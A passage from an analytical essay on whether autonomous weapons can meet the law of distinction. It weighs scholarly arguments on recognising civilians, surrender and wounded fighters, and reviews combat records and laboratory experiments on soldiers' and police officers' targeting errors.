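His division between perception and judgement is useful, but his findings on both need qualifying. The works he cites on machine perception include studies of software that reads mammograms and a company's scanner for hidden weapons. Success at these tasks is weak evidence of how well machines would perceive a street under fire. His finding on judgement predates general-purpose models that can answer questions about a scene. His legal conclusion is also too broad, since a weapon that targets submarines by their sound needs very little of the judgement he describes.

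Judgement raises d′ when it brings in information that the picture lacks. Suppose a camera picture alone gives a d′ of 1, and knowing the village gives an independent d′ of 2. An observer with both has a d′ of about 2.24, the square root of 1² + 2². With the firing threshold at zero, an observer with only the picture wrongly flags 302 of the town's 980 civilians, while one who also knows the village wrongly flags 129. However intelligent the observer is, they can't tell two people apart if the picture and the local knowledge together don't distinguish them.

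In his 2026 article for JURIST, Winter proposes as a remedy that a person supervise an autonomous weapon throughout its operation and be able to intervene, mainly because of the danger of biased software. A supervisor could catch some mistakes, but if he sees only what the weapon's camera transmits, he has to judge from the same poor picture. Supervision also removes much of these weapons' appeal to armies. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, point out that an enemy can jam the link to a human operator, and that future combat may move too fast for a human operator to keep up.

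### A civilian who may be taking part in hostilities

Critics often say that distinction requires understanding what people are thinking. Marcello Guarini and Paul Bello, for example, wrote that an attacker will often have to attribute mental states, such as intentions, to people to tell combatants from noncombatants. Whether this is true depends on the case, and it is most often true of civilians who take part in hostilities.

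Some participation in hostilities is visible. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, Wood reduces the machine's task to determining whether a person is armed and whether he is using the weapon in a way that makes him a lawful target, such as aiming it at friendly troops or protected people. He thinks object recognition can determine both, and that a machine limited to these cues would be unlikely to attack anyone the law protects.

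Even this cautious rule can go wrong. A shopkeeper who points a rifle at a looter is armed and is aiming at a civilian. But he is defending his shop, not helping one side of the war against the other, so he remains protected under the ICRC's conditions. To spare him, an observer must work out why he is aiming, perhaps from the broken window or the goods in the looter's arms. A soldier might miss this too, but a machine limited to Wood's two questions could not take it into account. Allowing the machine to target only people who aim at friendly troops would avoid this mistake, but it would then be unable to protect civilians from a massacre.

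Some participation in hostilities looks like ordinary life. A camera can't show whether a man on a roof with a phone is directing mortar fire, but an intercepted call might reveal whom he is speaking to and what he is saying. Someone digging beside a road may be burying a bomb or repairing a ditch, and an observer who knows when local farmers do such work has a better chance of telling which. In a civil war, what a person has done before can matter more than what he is doing when an attacker sees him. A fighting member of an organised armed group is a lawful target even while he is asleep or eating, so the attacker needs to know about his earlier conduct to identify him as one.

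Wood concedes that when no fighting is going on, it would be practically impossible for a machine to tell such fighters from civilians, but he replies that the same is true for soldiers. This is a good answer to critics who compare the machine with an all-knowing soldier. It holds where soldier and machine have equally little information about the place, but fails where the soldier knows the neighbourhood or can walk over and ask a question. Guarini and Bello warned against optimism about robots in places full of civilians until there had been much more progress, but they did not say that robots could never comply.

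### A fighter who is surrendering

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, thinks machines could have trouble recognising surrender even if they were good at finding soldiers. In *Twenty seconds to comply*, Sparrow (2015) suggests that a weapon might identify enemy troops by looking for a heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. Such a weapon would still flag a soldier who had just dropped his rifle and was standing over it with his hands up. To spare him, it would also have to recognise that he was surrendering.

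According to Sparrow, people who surrender intend to stop fighting and put themselves under the enemy's control, to have the enemy see this, and to make it so plain that failing to see it would be negligent. Because the signs of surrender vary and the two sides may understand them differently, Sparrow thinks recognising surrender requires recognising intentions, at which people are exceptionally good. He doesn't think the task impossible for machines in principle, but in 2015 he expected it to remain difficult for them for perhaps several decades.

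Wood answers that a surrendering fighter has to make his intention visible, so nobody needs to read his mind. The recognised signs also tend to involve giving up the means to fight. Wood notes reports that some South Korean sentry guns can call on people to surrender and can recognise several signs of surrender.

Wood's argument is stronger here, at least for genuine surrenders at close range. The third intention in Sparrow's own account supports it, because a surrender is easier to recognise when the person is trying to make it unmistakable. But a surrender can be clear to one observer and not to another. A soldier can see whether an enemy facing him is looking at him, but he may not know where a drone's camera is pointing or which gestures its software recognises.

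How much the machine has to interpret also depends on the type of target, as the table shows.

| Target | Usual sign of surrender | Difficulty for a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Tank | Turret reversed, hatches open, crew on top of the tank or beside it | Moderate: the signs are large and standard |
| Submarine | A message by underwater telephone, or surfacing with a white flag and the crew on deck or in boats | Moderate, for the same reason |
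| Warship | Flags and lights | Low: Sparrow thought machines already read these fairly well |
| Aircraft in flight | Disputed: Wood mentions waggling the wings, but Sparrow finds no widely agreed signal | There may be no signal to recognise |
| Infantry and irregular fighters | Weapons down, hands up, leaving cover | High, above all in cities and jungle |

Pretended surrender is harder because the enemy gives the signal without intending to surrender. Sparrow imagines a unit that signals surrender to a machine and starts shooting once the machine has called off its attack. The machine could presumably recognise that first deception. But if the unit signals surrender again, the machine has to determine whether the earlier signal was really a trick and whether this one is too. If it accepts every signal, enemies will learn to raise their hands whenever it appears and resume fighting when it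 leaves.

Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that enemies deceive human soldiers too, as Heller did about fighters who dress as civilians. That is correct, and an army can also program a machine to treat every surrender as real and accept that it will sometimes lose the machine, a risk it can't reasonably ask a soldier to take. This protects people who really are surrendering, but a weapon that anyone can stop by raising his hands is of little military use. The reply also assumes that the same tricks deceive machines and people about equally often. A trick that works on one copy of a program may work on every copy, whereas soldiers can warn each other.

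Even after recognising a surrender, most machines cannot take prisoners. Sparrow observes that people who have surrendered to a machine might be entitled to return to the fight after a reasonable time if no troops are near enough to collect them. Each side might then suspect all surrenders to machines, which would endanger those who surrender honestly.

One proposed solution is a radio beacon that soldiers could switch on to surrender. It could work for ships, aircraft and tanks, but Sparrow thinks it is wildly implausible that militias would equip their members with one. A soldier whose beacon was lost or broken could also be shot with his hands in the air, unless the machine could recognize older signs of surrender too.

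The time between launch and impact also matters. A heavy torpedo may run for as long as 40 minutes. If the target's crew surrenders in that time, Sparrow considers their deaths a tragedy but not a war crime. He describes such a weapon as being on a "tight leash", because the person who fires it has looked at the target and can take responsibility for the attack. A weapon on a "long leash" might roam a wide area for weeks and attack targets that nobody has looked at. If it recognises 95% of surrenders and its errors are independent, it has about a 40% chance of attacking at least one of the first ten surrendering units it meets. Sparrow remained undecided about whether such use could be ethical.

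Sparrow also asks how good a machine would have to be. The standard could be what soldiers actually do, what we can reasonably expect of a soldier who makes every proper effort, or something close to perfection. Arkin's argument uses the first standard. Sparrow points out that we already expect more of soldiers than they actually do, because they are sometimes negligent or don't bother to check. A machine could therefore do better than the average soldier and still fall short of what we owe the enemy's soldiers.

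### A wounded fighter

A wounded fighter is protected once he can no longer defend himself, which is a physical condition rather than an intention. Sensors may detect heavy bleeding, a missing limb or empty hands, but none of these is enough to show that he is defenceless. That often depends on whether he is conscious, and a man lying still behind a rifle may be unconscious, hiding or taking aim.

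A machine can resolve some of this uncertainty by waiting or moving closer. A medic or an infantryman can also shout at the fallen man or kick his rifle away. Local custom hardly matters here, and the relevant history covers only a few minutes. A soldier who saw the man fall has information that a drone arriving afterwards lacks.

In wars between regular armies, uniforms make it simple for a machine to tell which side a soldier is on, but not whether he is still fighting. A wounded or surrendering soldier wears the same uniform as before, so a weapon that attacks whatever matches an enemy uniform will correctly identify him as an enemy soldier and kill him.

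Wood accepts part of this. The law forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors, so he considers a weapon certain to kill every enemy soldier unlawful. He concludes that autonomous weapons arguably need at least some ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, unless a commander uses them in a way that avoids the problem. His example is a weapon that strikes once and cannot return to attack those it has wounded.

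The law protects anyone who is "in the power" of the enemy. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, Umbrello and Wood (2021) argue that as machines become far more capable than soldiers, the soldiers facing them will increasingly be in their power. An infantryman who can neither escape nor damage the machine attacking him would then be hors de combat, even if he were unhurt and had not surrendered. Umbrello and Wood conclude that hors de combat status depends on what both sides can do in a particular engagement, and that each type of autonomous weapon will probably need its own standard for judging it.

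If they are right, the machine has to compare its own abilities with those of its target, which it cannot do from a uniform or gesture. A more capable weapon could also lawfully attack fewer people. Wood seems to have changed his mind since. In *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, he argues that an enemy who is neither detained nor incapacitated can still choose to fight, however hopeless his position, and so is not truly defenceless. This later reading is much easier to apply on a battlefield, including for a machine, which would have to look only for capture, surrender or incapacity.

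### Where the replies succeed

Two of the replies apply to all three cases. One is that the law governs how people use weapons and does not require the weapons themselves to discriminate. Wood points out that a rifle or an artillery shell cannot tell a civilian from a soldier, yet armies may use both lawfully. Schmitt and Thurnher, two professors at the United States Naval War College, likewise separate weapons that are unlawful in themselves from lawful weapons used unlawfully. They accept that some conceivable autonomous weapons would be unlawful in themselves, but do not think this justifies banning the rest.

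This reply defeats the claim that every autonomous weapon is unlawful because machines lack understanding, and it applies equally to a more recent version of that claim. GIGA (2026), a German research institute, states that the autonomous weapons deployed in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan cannot reliably distinguish civilians from combatants in complex urban areas and therefore contravene the 1977 Protocol. Even if the weapons cannot make that distinction reliably, it does not follow that every use of them contravenes the Protocol, because a weapon that would be indiscriminate in a crowded street might be lawful against tanks in an empty desert. Wood (2024), in *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, objects for a similar reason to treating reliability as one simple measure.

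But the reply is about lawfulness, and it doesn't show that a machine would discriminate better than a soldier. It relies on the commander's understanding, because he must know in advance what the weapon is likely to meet. For an anti-tank weapon this is often possible. Some detect vehicles by sound or ground vibrations, and Wood warns that they can mistake farm or construction machinery for armour, but a commander can find out whether there are tractors in the area. In a city, he would have to foresee which residents will pick up a rifle in the next two hours and why, which is impossible.

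The other general reply is to limit machines to targets whose status is beyond doubt, as Trabucco and Heller suggest. Missiles in flight, submarines and tanks of a known type would qualify. Soldiers in uniform would qualify only if the machine could also detect surrender and incapacity, or if the commander controlled it so closely that a person had just checked for both.

In *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014), Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law at the University of Geneva, argues that an autonomous weapon needs constant updates on the military advantage of attacking something to determine whether it is a military objective. A bridge that an army needs on Monday may be useless to it on Tuesday, after the front has moved, so a list of approved targets can go out of date while the weapon is in the air. Tanks are less of a problem because their military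 character doesn't depend on how they are used that day. Sassòli also calls for agreed parameters for comparing how machines and human attackers perform.

John Canning, an early participant in the American policy debate, proposed that autonomous weapons should attack only other unmanned systems, enemy weapons, or troops who are firing at the time. In wars fought among civilians, this restriction leaves very little for the machine to do. Sparrow expects that enemy troops would soon learn to stop firing whenever such a machine came near, which would be legal. The machine could still be worth having, because it would silence their guns while it stayed overhead. But it would not find the lookout, the man burying a roadside bomb or the fighter eating dinner at home. An army would still need people, or much better information than a camera provides, to attack any of them lawfully.

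## What combat records and surveys show about soldiers' errors

Soldiers sometimes attack people the law protects, even though they can question people in person and some of them know the area well. The best-known evidence about these errors concerns American forces, who have tracked civilian casualties, investigated friendly fire and surveyed their own troops.

### Misidentification in Afghanistan

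*Redefining Human Control* (2018), a review by Larry Lewis for the research body CNA, reported that misidentification caused about half of all the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. In these cases, troops mistook civilians for military targets and attacked them. Most of the other victims were bystanders, hurt in attacks on real military targets. Lewis analysed civilian casualties for the American military for years, and writers on autonomous weapons quote this figure more often than any other.

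Trabucco and Heller cite this review for the claim that misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties during the war, a much larger group than the review covered. *Recounting the Dead*, a study of civilians killed or injured by international forces, cites a 2014 finding that insurgents caused over 80% of civilian casualties. If that figure and the review's hold for the same years, American misidentification accounts for less than a tenth of all civilian casualties.

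Lewis does not say how many casualties the share is based on or which years it covers. He had written in Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis' *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013) that reliable numbers existed only from 2009, the eighth year of the war, so the share probably describes the later years best. The 2018 review refers to half of casualties, whereas Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), in *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, write that misidentification was a factor "about half the time" in the incidents they studied. The share of casualties and the share of incidents could differ a good deal, because one air strike can kill many more people than one rifle shot.

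All three works share an author and draw on much the same military records, so they are not independent evidence. According to Lewis and Ilachinski, international forces began keeping those records in late 2008 to rebut outside allegations and only later used them to learn from mistakes. Even so, the finding surprised the military, because commanders had assumed that nearly all the civilians they harmed were bystanders. Their early measures failed partly because of that assumption.

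Lewis and Ilachinski divide misidentification into two types. In a misperception, troops mistakenly judge from someone's appearance or behaviour that he is a threat. In a misassociation, they have correct information about a fighter but attach it to the wrong person, for example when drone operators following a fighter's car start following a different one without noticing. Better recognition of rifles and uniforms would help prevent misperceptions, but preventing misassociations requires keeping track of a target over time.

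### The girls cutting grass

Trabucco and Heller's grass-cutting scenario is a real case of misperception, which CNA describes in detail. On 15 May 2011, American soldiers at an observation post in the mountains of Kunar Province saw four people on the next ridge who seemed to be digging and moving rocks. Fighters had attacked the soldiers every day of the previous week, and an earlier attack had come from near that spot. None of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers took them for men. One seemed to have a weapon slung over their back. The commander judged the group an imminent threat and approved an attack in self-defence.

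An hour later, the district police told the unit that it had hit civilians. The attack had killed one girl and wounded four others, all between 6 and 17 years old. They had been gathering grass for their animals and had taken off their headscarves to carry it in.

The table compares the four recognitions that Trabucco and Heller think the case required with what happened.

| What the attacker had to recognise | What the soldiers saw | What they concluded | What was true |
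|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary clothing, not a uniform | Four people without headscarves | They were men | They were girls, using their headscarves to carry grass |
| No badge or sign of an armed group | CNA mentions no such sign | CNA mentions no error here | The girls belonged to no armed group |
| Cutting grass, not building a position | Apparent digging and moving of rocks | Fighters were improving their position | The girls were gathering fodder |
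| Sickles, not rifles | An object slung over someone's back | It was a weapon | The girls were carrying metal sickles |

The list of four leaves out some of the soldiers' errors. They misjudged the girls' sex and age. These don't determine whether a person is a lawful target, but judging either correctly might have made the soldiers look again. They also counted four people, but the attack hit five.

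The errors were not independent either. The soldiers expected an attack, and each ambiguous detail seemed to fit that expectation. Someone who believes he is watching men prepare a firing position is more likely to mistake a sickle for a rifle. The earlier calculation, which multiplied the success rates of the four steps to get 81%, doesn't fit a case like this one, because a single wrong assumption can cause errors at several steps.

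A machine would not have feared the next attack, but it would have needed a starting estimate of how likely people on that ridge were to be fighters. The soldiers' estimate was understandable after the week they had had, but they did not know how often villagers went there. Suppose that what they saw was five times as likely to come from fighters as from villagers. If both groups used the ridge equally often, the chance that these were fighters would be 83%. If villagers used it nine times as often, it would be only 36%. A machine with a record of attacks but no record of harvests would make the same mistake as the soldiers.

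Trabucco and Heller write that the soldiers violated the principle of distinction. CNA treats the case as human error and notes that under the law only intentional acts or serious negligence can be war crimes. Whether the attack was unlawful depends mainly on whether the soldiers could feasibly have checked further, for example by finding a better view or calling in a drone if they had time. The following year, according to Amnesty International's *Left in the Dark* (2016), an American plane dropped at least two bombs on women collecting firewood in the mountains of Laghman Province and killed seven women and girls.

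### Mistakes with other causes

CNA describes two further cases in which someone nearby had the information the shooters needed. In one, in February 2010, after a roadside bomb and gunfire from a compound, American snipers shot a man who climbed out of a ditch holding what looked like a weapon. The Afghan police beside them then recognised him as a local farmer. Critics say machines lack this sort of local knowledge, but the Americans lacked it too. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis reports that operations with Afghan partners tended to cause fewer civilian casualties than operations by international forces alone. That fits the idea that local knowledge raises d′, although the two kinds of operation may have differed in other ways.

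Nine days later, in Uruzgan Province, the crew of a Predator drone watched two SUVs, and later a pickup truck, for about three and a half hours. The vehicles changed direction several times, stopped so that the passengers could pray, and ended up about 12 kilometres from the American troops they were supposedly about to attack. Image analysts told the drone crew that they had seen children, but the troops on the ground never learned this. The crew also described the convoy to the troops in more threatening terms than the analysts had used. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that women were present.

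The Uruzgan attack does not fit well with the argument that danger explains soldiers' errors, because the drone crew was in no danger and had hours to look. More patience and better cameras would not have helped much, because someone had already recognised the children and the warning did not get through. However, a human observer noticed the clothes and stopped the attack.

Soldiers and drivers at checkpoints in Iraq often misunderstood each other. Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis counts over 500 civilian casualties in the first half of 2005 from incidents at checkpoints and around convoys, where troops fired on people who seemed to ignore warnings. Lewis and Ilachinski explain that drivers could easily miss a waving soldier in the dust, and that some took a green warning laser as a signal to go. The soldiers correctly saw that a car had not stopped but misjudged the reason. They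 also tended to fire from much farther away than self-defence required, when they could have waited for more evidence. In the terms used earlier, they set the firing threshold lower than necessary.

### Better results from the same soldiers

Commanders in Afghanistan reduced these errors. From 2009, under General Stanley McChrystal, the international force told troops to take time before firing when they could. It used drones and other surveillance to learn what normal life in an area looked like, and planners put snipers in position beforehand so that troops would need fewer air strikes. Civilian harm fell by 20% within the first year, according to Lewis and Ilachinski, and harm per operation also fell where analysts could measure it.

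Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found no apparent harm to the missions and no increase in casualties among the troops. If the soldiers had only raised their threshold for firing, they would probably have let more fighters go and perhaps lost more of their own troops. The lack of visible harm suggests either that they also became better at telling fighters from civilians or that the old threshold had been needlessly low. Lewis helped design some of the changes he later assessed, so an outside evaluation would be more convincing.

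This partly answers Heller, who doubts that training can correct soldiers' biases, because combat leaves no time to reflect. CNA attributes much of the improvement to doing more of the thinking beforehand, which left soldiers fewer judgements to make during combat. Comparisons of future machines with soldiers should therefore allow for soldiers improving too. The improvement had limits, since the attack on the grass-cutters came almost two years after the new policy began.

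### Friendly fire in the Gulf War

Researchers can also study misidentification through friendly fire. Soldiers almost never want to shoot their own side, and investigators can usually establish who the victims were, which is often difficult with civilians. Trabucco and Heller use figures from the 1991 Gulf War to argue that soldiers are prone to serious identification errors. They state that friendly fire accounted for 24% of American casualties, but the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study for the US Congress, gives this as the share of combat deaths. The share is smaller if the wounded are included, and close to zero if friendly fire victims are counted as a share of everyone American forces hit.

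| Measure | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| American combat deaths due to friendly fire | 35 of 148 | 24% |
| American wounded due to friendly fire | 72 of 467 | 15% |
| All American casualties due to friendly fire | 107 of 615 | 17% |
| Americans among all the casualties that American forces inflicted | 107 of about 20,100 | 0.5% |

The last row follows a suggestion in the Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Introduction and Historical Perspective*, which uses a conservative estimate of 20,000 enemy casualties. The first three percentages are high partly because Iraqi forces killed and wounded so few Americans. If they had killed ten times as many, the share of deaths from friendly fire would have fallen to about 3%, even though American gunners would have been no better at recognising targets.

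The figure for vehicles has a similar weakness. American fire destroyed 27 of the 35 American tanks and Bradley fighting vehicles lost, or 77%. According to Time, the 27 were seven tanks and 20 of the 25 Bradleys lost. The other three tanks may be the three damaged ones that, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, American crews destroyed on purpose to keep them from the enemy. If so, the enemy destroyed only five of the 35 vehicles, all of them Bradleys.

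Eight of the 35 deaths had nothing to do with recognition. Seven marines died when a missile malfunctioned in flight, and a soldier died when an artillery round burst too early. In an Army review of 58 earlier incidents, from the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, misidentification was the main cause of 26% and poor coordination was the main cause of 45%.

The task also differed from telling civilians from fighters, because the gunners had to tell one armoured vehicle from another. According to the Center for Army Lessons Learned, 12 of the Army's 15 friendly-fire incidents in 1991 were direct-fire engagements involving vehicles, and 11 of those 12 happened at night. The gunners were looking through dust, smoke or rain, often at ranges where they could hit a vehicle but not identify it.

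Armies can also prevent much friendly fire in ways that do not protect civilians, such as having units share their positions and carry devices that answer an electronic query. CNA found that American forces reduced friendly fire sooner and more easily than civilian casualties. An autonomous weapon that never fired on its own side might be relying on signals that civilians cannot send.

Friendly fire shows that soldiers make lethal mistakes even when they badly want to avoid them. In March 2003, near Basra in Iraq, two American pilots saw orange on a convoy and wondered whether it was a panel marking friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, who told them no friendly forces were near. They decided the orange objects were rockets, which they had expected to find, and attacked a British unit, killing one soldier and wounding four. The pilots had noticed the right clue but dismissed it,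 much as Arkin's idea of "scenario fulfillment" would predict.

### Soldiers who knew whom they were hurting

Lewis's work covers only accidental harm. For deliberate abuse, Arkin relies on a survey by the US Army's Mental Health Advisory Team (2006), the fourth in a series on troops in Iraq. The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers* reports a sample of 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines. The survey was the first in the series to ask about battlefield ethics and the treatment of Iraqi civilians, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Long tours in Iraq may be a minefield for mental health*.

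The team asked troops what they had done to non-combatants, what they thought of them and whether they would report a comrade's abuses. About 10%, or roughly 180 people, said they had mistreated non-combatants. The survey counted unnecessarily damaging or destroying Iraqi property and unnecessarily hitting or kicking a non-combatant as mistreatment. It did not count shootings, so the 10% is not the share of troops who had wrongly killed someone.

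Troops who reported high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to report mistreatment as those who reported little. This is the main evidence behind Arkin's claim that a machine without anger would behave better. But the survey recorded anger and conduct at the same time, and heavy combat could increase both. Troops who fight more lose more friends, and they also search more houses and detain more people, which gives them more chances to abuse someone. The survey therefore does not show how much less mistreatment there would have been if the same troops had been calm.

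People may also hide misconduct, even in a survey, so the true share could be higher than 10%. The U.S. Army described the results more favourably than the answers justified. In its *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*, an official says that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them or mistreat any non-combatants, although about a tenth of the sample had reported doing so.

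A soldier who kicks a detainee or smashes a family's furniture usually knows that his victims are civilians, so better recognition would not stop him. Better recognition could have saved the girls in Kunar, because those soldiers wanted to hit fighters and mistook the girls for them.

Some cases are hard to place on either side of this division. In the same survey, 17% of troops agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents. A soldier who believes this might shoot a farmer without hating him or trying hard to find out who he is, and could honestly say afterwards that he took the man for an insurgent. Investigators often depend on the shooter's account of what he saw, so some reckless or deliberate killings may be recorded as misidentification.

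### The shots nobody fired

Calculating soldiers' false-positive rate requires knowing how many protected people they considered as possible targets and correctly spared. Armies investigate shootings, but they rarely record a decision not to shoot. A few are known because someone thought them instructive. Lewis and Ilachinski describe a soldier at a checkpoint who, in hazy weather, fired a second warning flare instead of shooting at a car, and the driver stopped. They also describe a helicopter crew that suspected two people of burying a bomb in a road, moved to get a different view and saw that the two were children. In the Gulf War, a tank gunner held fire on vehicles his unit had taken for Iraqi ones when his thermal sight showed the hot wheels of American vehicles.

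Without a count of such decisions, the same casualty records fit very different levels of skill. Suppose that soldiers wrongly shot 100 civilians and correctly identified 90% of the fighters they saw. If they had considered 10,000 civilians as possible targets, their false-positive rate would be 1% and their d′ about 3.6. If they had considered a million, the rate would be 0.01% and d′ about 5. The hit rate is also unknown, because when soldiers mistake a fighter for a farmer, he usually walks away and no one learns of the mistake.

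Lewis and Ilachinski recommend tracking the share of strikes that harm civilians. This helps a commander notice that things are getting worse, but it covers only occasions when somebody fired, and it counts civilians mistaken for targets together with bystanders. It also depends on where the strikes take place, so a force could improve its figure by moving from a city to a desert without getting better at telling protected people from lawful targets.

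Training exercises come closest to supplying the missing numbers. At the Army's National Training Center in California, weapons fire laser pulses, and detectors on vehicles and soldiers register the hits. The Center for Army Lessons Learned reports that, in data from 1986 to 1990, up to 10.9% of attempted direct-fire engagements under some conditions were against friendly forces, and about 5% of recorded hits were on friendly forces. These figures compare wrong shots with right ones, which is seldom possible with battlefield records. But they cover friendly troops, not civilians, and the system did not record when a gunner looked at a friendly tank and held his fire.

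## Experiments on fear, anger and stress in the decision to fire

Armies rarely record a decision to hold fire, but researchers in a laboratory can record every one. They also know who is armed, because they made the pictures or hired the actors. They can therefore calculate both d′ and the firing threshold, c, and see which changes when people are frightened, tired or angry. If emotion causes most of the errors, calm people in a safe room should make few.

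### Errors without fear

The psychologist Joshua Correll and his colleagues began developing a video game for such experiments in 2000. The University of Colorado's *Police Officer's Dilemma* explains that players see young men, half of them Black and half White, against backgrounds such as parks and city streets. Players have to shoot the armed men and spare the others, usually with less than a second to respond.

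Correll's group used the game to measure racial bias, and the results show that expectations can change whom people shoot even when nothing threatens them. Yara Mekawi and Konrad Bresin's meta-analysis combined 42 such studies. WRVO (2015) reported that people shot armed Black men faster than armed White men and generally had a lower threshold for shooting Black targets. The average difference in threshold in the published analysis was small, at about 0.19 standard deviations. Some experiments have also found a lower d′. In one, people were worse at distinguishing guns from harmless objects when a Black man was holding them.

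Stelter, Essien and colleagues (2026), in *Police officers' prejudice and distrust towards racialized groups*, tested 208 German police officers and 237 civilians on a version closer to recent wars, with Arab and White men as targets. Both groups had a slightly lower threshold for Arab targets, by about 0.07 among the police and 0.06 among the civilians. In the hypothetical town used earlier, lowering c from 0 to −0.07 would add about 7 civilians to the 49 wrongly flagged. The difference arose mostly because participants failed to shoot armed Arab men less often than armed White men. They did not shoot unarmed Arab men significantly more often than unarmed White men.

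Other studies of police have had mixed results. Stelter and colleagues list some that found no bias and one that found officers favouring Black targets. Small changes to the task may also affect the results, since earlier experiments in Germany found a bias when people had 850 milliseconds to respond but none when they had 630.

Pleskac, Cesario and colleagues used a more realistic task in *Modeling police officers' deadly force decisions in an immersive shooting simulator* (2025), in which 659 Milwaukee officers responded to video scenarios with a realistic handgun. The officers mistakenly shot unarmed Black suspects more often than unarmed White ones, but only when the suspects weren't behaving antagonistically. *Pleskac, Cesario, Johnson, & Gagnon (2025) find Evidence of Racial Bias* (2025), a critical blog post on Replication Index, puts the ratio at about 1.5, with a 95% confidence interval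 from about 1.0 to 2.0, so the true difference could be very small.

Pleskac and colleagues traced the racial difference to how officers took in evidence once they could see the object, which is closer to d′ than to the threshold. The type of scenario and the suspect's behaviour mattered more than race, and they affected the threshold by changing how ready officers were to shoot before any object appeared.

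Since a machine can also start from a bad assumption, removing emotion would leave this source of error in place.

### Holding a gun

Jessica Witt and James Brockmole reported in 2012 that people are more likely to see guns when they are holding one. Intagliata's *Gun-Toting Increases Bias to See Guns Toted* describes the experiments. Volunteers held either a toy gun from a games console or a foam ball while looking at pictures of people holding guns or harmless objects such as soda cans. Those with the toy gun more often mistook a harmless object for a gun. In a variation, people holding shoes were more likely to see shoes. Witt and Brockmole found that holding a gun lowered the threshold for judging an object to be a gun. Merely having a gun in the room did not produce the effect, so they attributed it to preparing to use the object.

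The evidence for this bias is weaker than Trabucco and Heller claim. They call the results "unequivocal" and suggest that the same bias could make a soldier take a sickle for a rifle. One of the original experiments had only 38 participants and found an effect of about 0.37 standard deviations. In a larger replication, 212 students held a toy gun or a spatula while deciding whether a masked man had a gun or a shoe. Holding the gun did not change the measure of threshold, and the data favoured no effect by about seven to one. It did make people 6 milliseconds slower to respond to shoes relative to guns, and it shifted their accuracy in favour of guns by 1.4 percentage points.

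A bias of that size would explain very few wartime shootings. It also has little to do with emotion, since nobody in these experiments was in danger.

### Fear

In *Shoot or don't shoot?*, Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012) had 36 police officers face life-size video suspects who either drew a gun and fired or showed empty hands and surrendered. In one condition, the researchers frightened the officers with a cannon that fired small plastic pellets at their legs when a suspect shot. In the other, they left the cannon in place but switched it off.

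Tactical Science's *The Anxiety Bias* reports that the officers shot about 12% of the surrendering suspects when the cannon was off and about 18% when it was on. Heller quotes a stronger statement from the original paper, that errors almost doubled, to nearly 20%. Either figure is direct evidence that fear endangers people who are surrendering.

Twenty of the officers wore eye trackers, and fear barely changed where they looked. Their wrongful shots came about 100 milliseconds sooner than their correct ones, which suggests that they often fired before they had properly seen the suspect's hands. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues concluded that the officers were acting on the threat they expected, and that the cannon had lowered their threshold for firing.

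They are probably right, although a lower threshold should also make officers shoot more of the armed suspects. That increase is hard to detect when they already shoot nearly all of them. Suppose the officers shot 95% of the armed suspects when calm. With the 12% false-positive rate, that gives a d′ of about 2.8. If lowering the threshold alone then raised false positives to 18%, the hit rate would rise only to 97%. An officer who fires early, before seeing the hands, also has less evidence to go on. Impatience can therefore lower d′ as well as the threshold, and both effects support Arkin's argument for a robot that can wait.

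*Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior* (2012) found a similar pattern in an experiment with an approaching suspect. Officers fired earlier under high threat, but their judgements of the suspect's distance did not change, and they underestimated it whether or not they were under threat.

An officer who fires early may have a good reason. *Shoot or Don't Shoot? Tactical Gaze Control and Visual Attention Training* cites an experiment in which a suspect with his gun pointed at the ground took an average of 360 milliseconds to raise it and fire. Officers already aiming at him took 380 milliseconds to fire back. Machines can risk waiting, so the case for giving them a higher threshold for firing does not depend on soldiers being irrational.

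### When soldiers are the subjects

Cantelon, Navarro and colleagues (2024), in *Emotional, physiological, biochemical, and behavioral responses to acute stress and uncertainty*, found much less effect on soldiers. They put 79 male soldiers into a virtual environment and had them tell friendly figures from enemy ones by their camouflage. After each mistake, a belt gave the soldier an electric shock in one session and only vibrated in the other.

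The threat of a shock made no significant difference to d′ or to the threshold, though d′ was higher with the threat (1.4 against 1.1). Soldiers under threat decided earlier, while the figure was farther away (an effect of 0.27 standard deviations), and felt less confident (0.53 standard deviations).

Blurring the difference between the two camouflage patterns had a much larger effect, as the table shows.

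| Condition | Friendly figures shot, clear pattern | Friendly figures shot, unclear pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of shock | 12% | 27% |
| Vibration only | 11% | 29% |

The unclear patterns lowered d′, but they also lowered the threshold for shooting. Soldiers became more ready to shoot when they could not see well, whether or not they risked a shock. The law requires the opposite, because it presumes that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. Designers could program a machine to raise its threshold as the picture gets worse, but this would work only if the machine's certainty figures fell at the same time.

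The experiment is weaker evidence about fear than its design suggests, because the belt did not frighten the soldiers much. Their anxiety scores stayed in the range that counts as low or none. Cantelon and colleagues note that earlier studies with predictable shocks found a lower threshold, whereas unpredictable shocks have repeatedly helped people hold back.

Stress can also accompany better decisions. In *Stress-induced cortisol facilitates threat-related decision making among police officers* (Akinola and Mendes, 2012), 81 officers handled an angry complaint in front of evaluators and then played Correll's game. Among the 73 with usable results, those with larger rises in cortisol, a stress hormone, made fewer errors on armed Black targets relative to armed White ones. Fewer of these errors could mean better recognition or greater readiness to shoot. The study also had no unstressed group,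 so the hormone may not have caused the difference. *A Reasonable Officer*, a study of police in realistic scenarios, describes the wider evidence as mixed, since arousal that suits the situation can help, while too much or too little does harm.

### Exhaustion and anger

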